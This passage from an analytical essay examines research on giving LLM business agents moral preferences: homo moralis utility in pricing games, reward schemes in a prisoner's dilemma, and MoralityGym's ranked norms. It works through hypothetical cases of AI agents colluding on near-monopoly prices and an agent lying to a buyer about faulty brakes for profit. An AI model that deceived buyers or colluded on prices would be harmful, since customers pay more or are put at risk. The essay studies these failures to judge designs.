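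Lu and colleagues see the first pattern as self-interest and the second as a consistent moral rule, but neither reading is convincing. A purely selfish passenger shouldn't care who else is in the car, since they would die either way, and should prefer a car that protects its occupants. Yet the selfish model's likelihood of buying that car was 0 with a relative and about 1 with a colleague. The moral model's answers were close to the 66 and 71 given by GPT-4o without the extra training, so the training may have had little to do with them.

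The models also played the two-firm pricing game under two sets of instructions. One stressed long-run profit, which tends to encourage high prices. The other encouraged the agents to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices when two copies of the same model competed.

| | Long-run profit | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
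| Trained to be selfish | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Trained to be moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral models charged the least both times. When told about undercutting, they charged slightly less than the competitive price of $1.47. Lu and colleagues suggest that such training could make collusion less likely. But each average comes from the last 20 rounds of only three runs, so differences of a few cents may be due to chance.

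The low prices are also surprising, because the *homo moralis* formula points the other way. If both firms charge $1.93, both earn more than if they compete, so a firm that asks "what if we both did this?" has a reason to raise its price. For a single round of this game, the formula gives the following prices when both firms have the same κ:

| κ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
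| Price | $1.47 | $1.58 | $1.71 | $1.83 | $1.93 |

By this calculation, the more "moral" the firms are, the closer they come to a monopoly. Lu and colleagues describe the price below $1.47 as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That explanation requires "everyone" to include the customers, but the formula covers only the players, and the customers aren't players in this game. Something other than the formula probably led the trained models to charge less.

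### When only one side can act

The question "What if both did this?" is clear when both sides face the same choice, as when two firms set prices, but less clear when their roles differ. For example, a landlord can't usefully ask what would happen if her tenant also raised the rent, because the tenant doesn't charge rent.

Lu and colleagues deal with this in their training games by giving each player an equal chance of either role. "Both acting alike" then means that both follow the same plan for each role. But a business agent may sell for years without ever being the customer.

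Suppose an agent is selling a car with faulty brakes. Compared with telling the truth, lying about the brakes would gain the seller $3,000 and cost the buyer $5,000. If the agent considers only what would happen if all sellers lied to their own buyers, each seller still gains $3,000. If it weighs outcomes as though it had an equal chance of being the seller or the buyer, a rule of lying when selling loses an average of $1,000, so the rule fails the test.

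But the agent knows that it is the seller. Its utility from lying is (1 − κ) × 3,000 − κ × 1,000, which is positive as long as κ is below 3/4. With Lu and colleagues' value of 0.5, the agent gains $1,000 from lying, so it lies. Imagining the other role helps because it brings the buyer's loss into the calculation, but designers then have to decide whose roles the agent should imagine and how large κ should be. They face much the same choices when they put a weight on other people's interests directly.

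### Moral rewards and ranked norms

Designers can also reward moral behaviour directly. Lu and colleagues build on *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, which explored fine-tuning language models towards cooperative moral behaviour. The effect of a moral reward depends on what it is given for. The table compares two simple moral rewards with the economists' utility functions in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the agent can predict the other player's move.

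| What the agent maximises | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defects | Defects |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.6 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The sum of both payoffs | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting against a cooperator | Cooperates | Defects |

An agent that maximises the sum, which is a utilitarian reward, cooperates even with a player who always defects, so that player can exploit it indefinitely. The penalty in the last row applies to a type of act, betraying someone who cooperates, so the agent can still protect itself against players who defect.

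Both rewards can harm customers in the pricing game. Two agents that maximise the sum of their firms' profits will charge the monopoly price, and a penalty for undercutting a rival who keeps prices high would have the same effect. If the sum also gave full weight to the customers' gains, the best price would be $1, which is what the item costs to supply, so the firms would make no profit. Few companies would choose to run such an agent, much as Russell doubted that anyone would buy a robot that left for Somalia.

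*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks moral norms instead of giving morality a single weight. Its 98 test environments are grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can, for example, save five people by pushing one person in front of a trolley. If the designers rank "do not personally cause harm" above "minimise deaths", the higher norm counts 200 times as much in the agent's moral score, so a 1 per cent improvement on it is worth more than perfect compliance with the lower one. The agent's task performance has a separate score.

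Rosen and colleagues did not test business agents, but a company could apply their idea by ranking "make no false claims" above any norm about helping its owner, and both above profit. An agent that followed this ranking would not lie about the brakes, however profitable the lie. But if it wrongly believed it had sent a payment, it could still email a competitor to say so.
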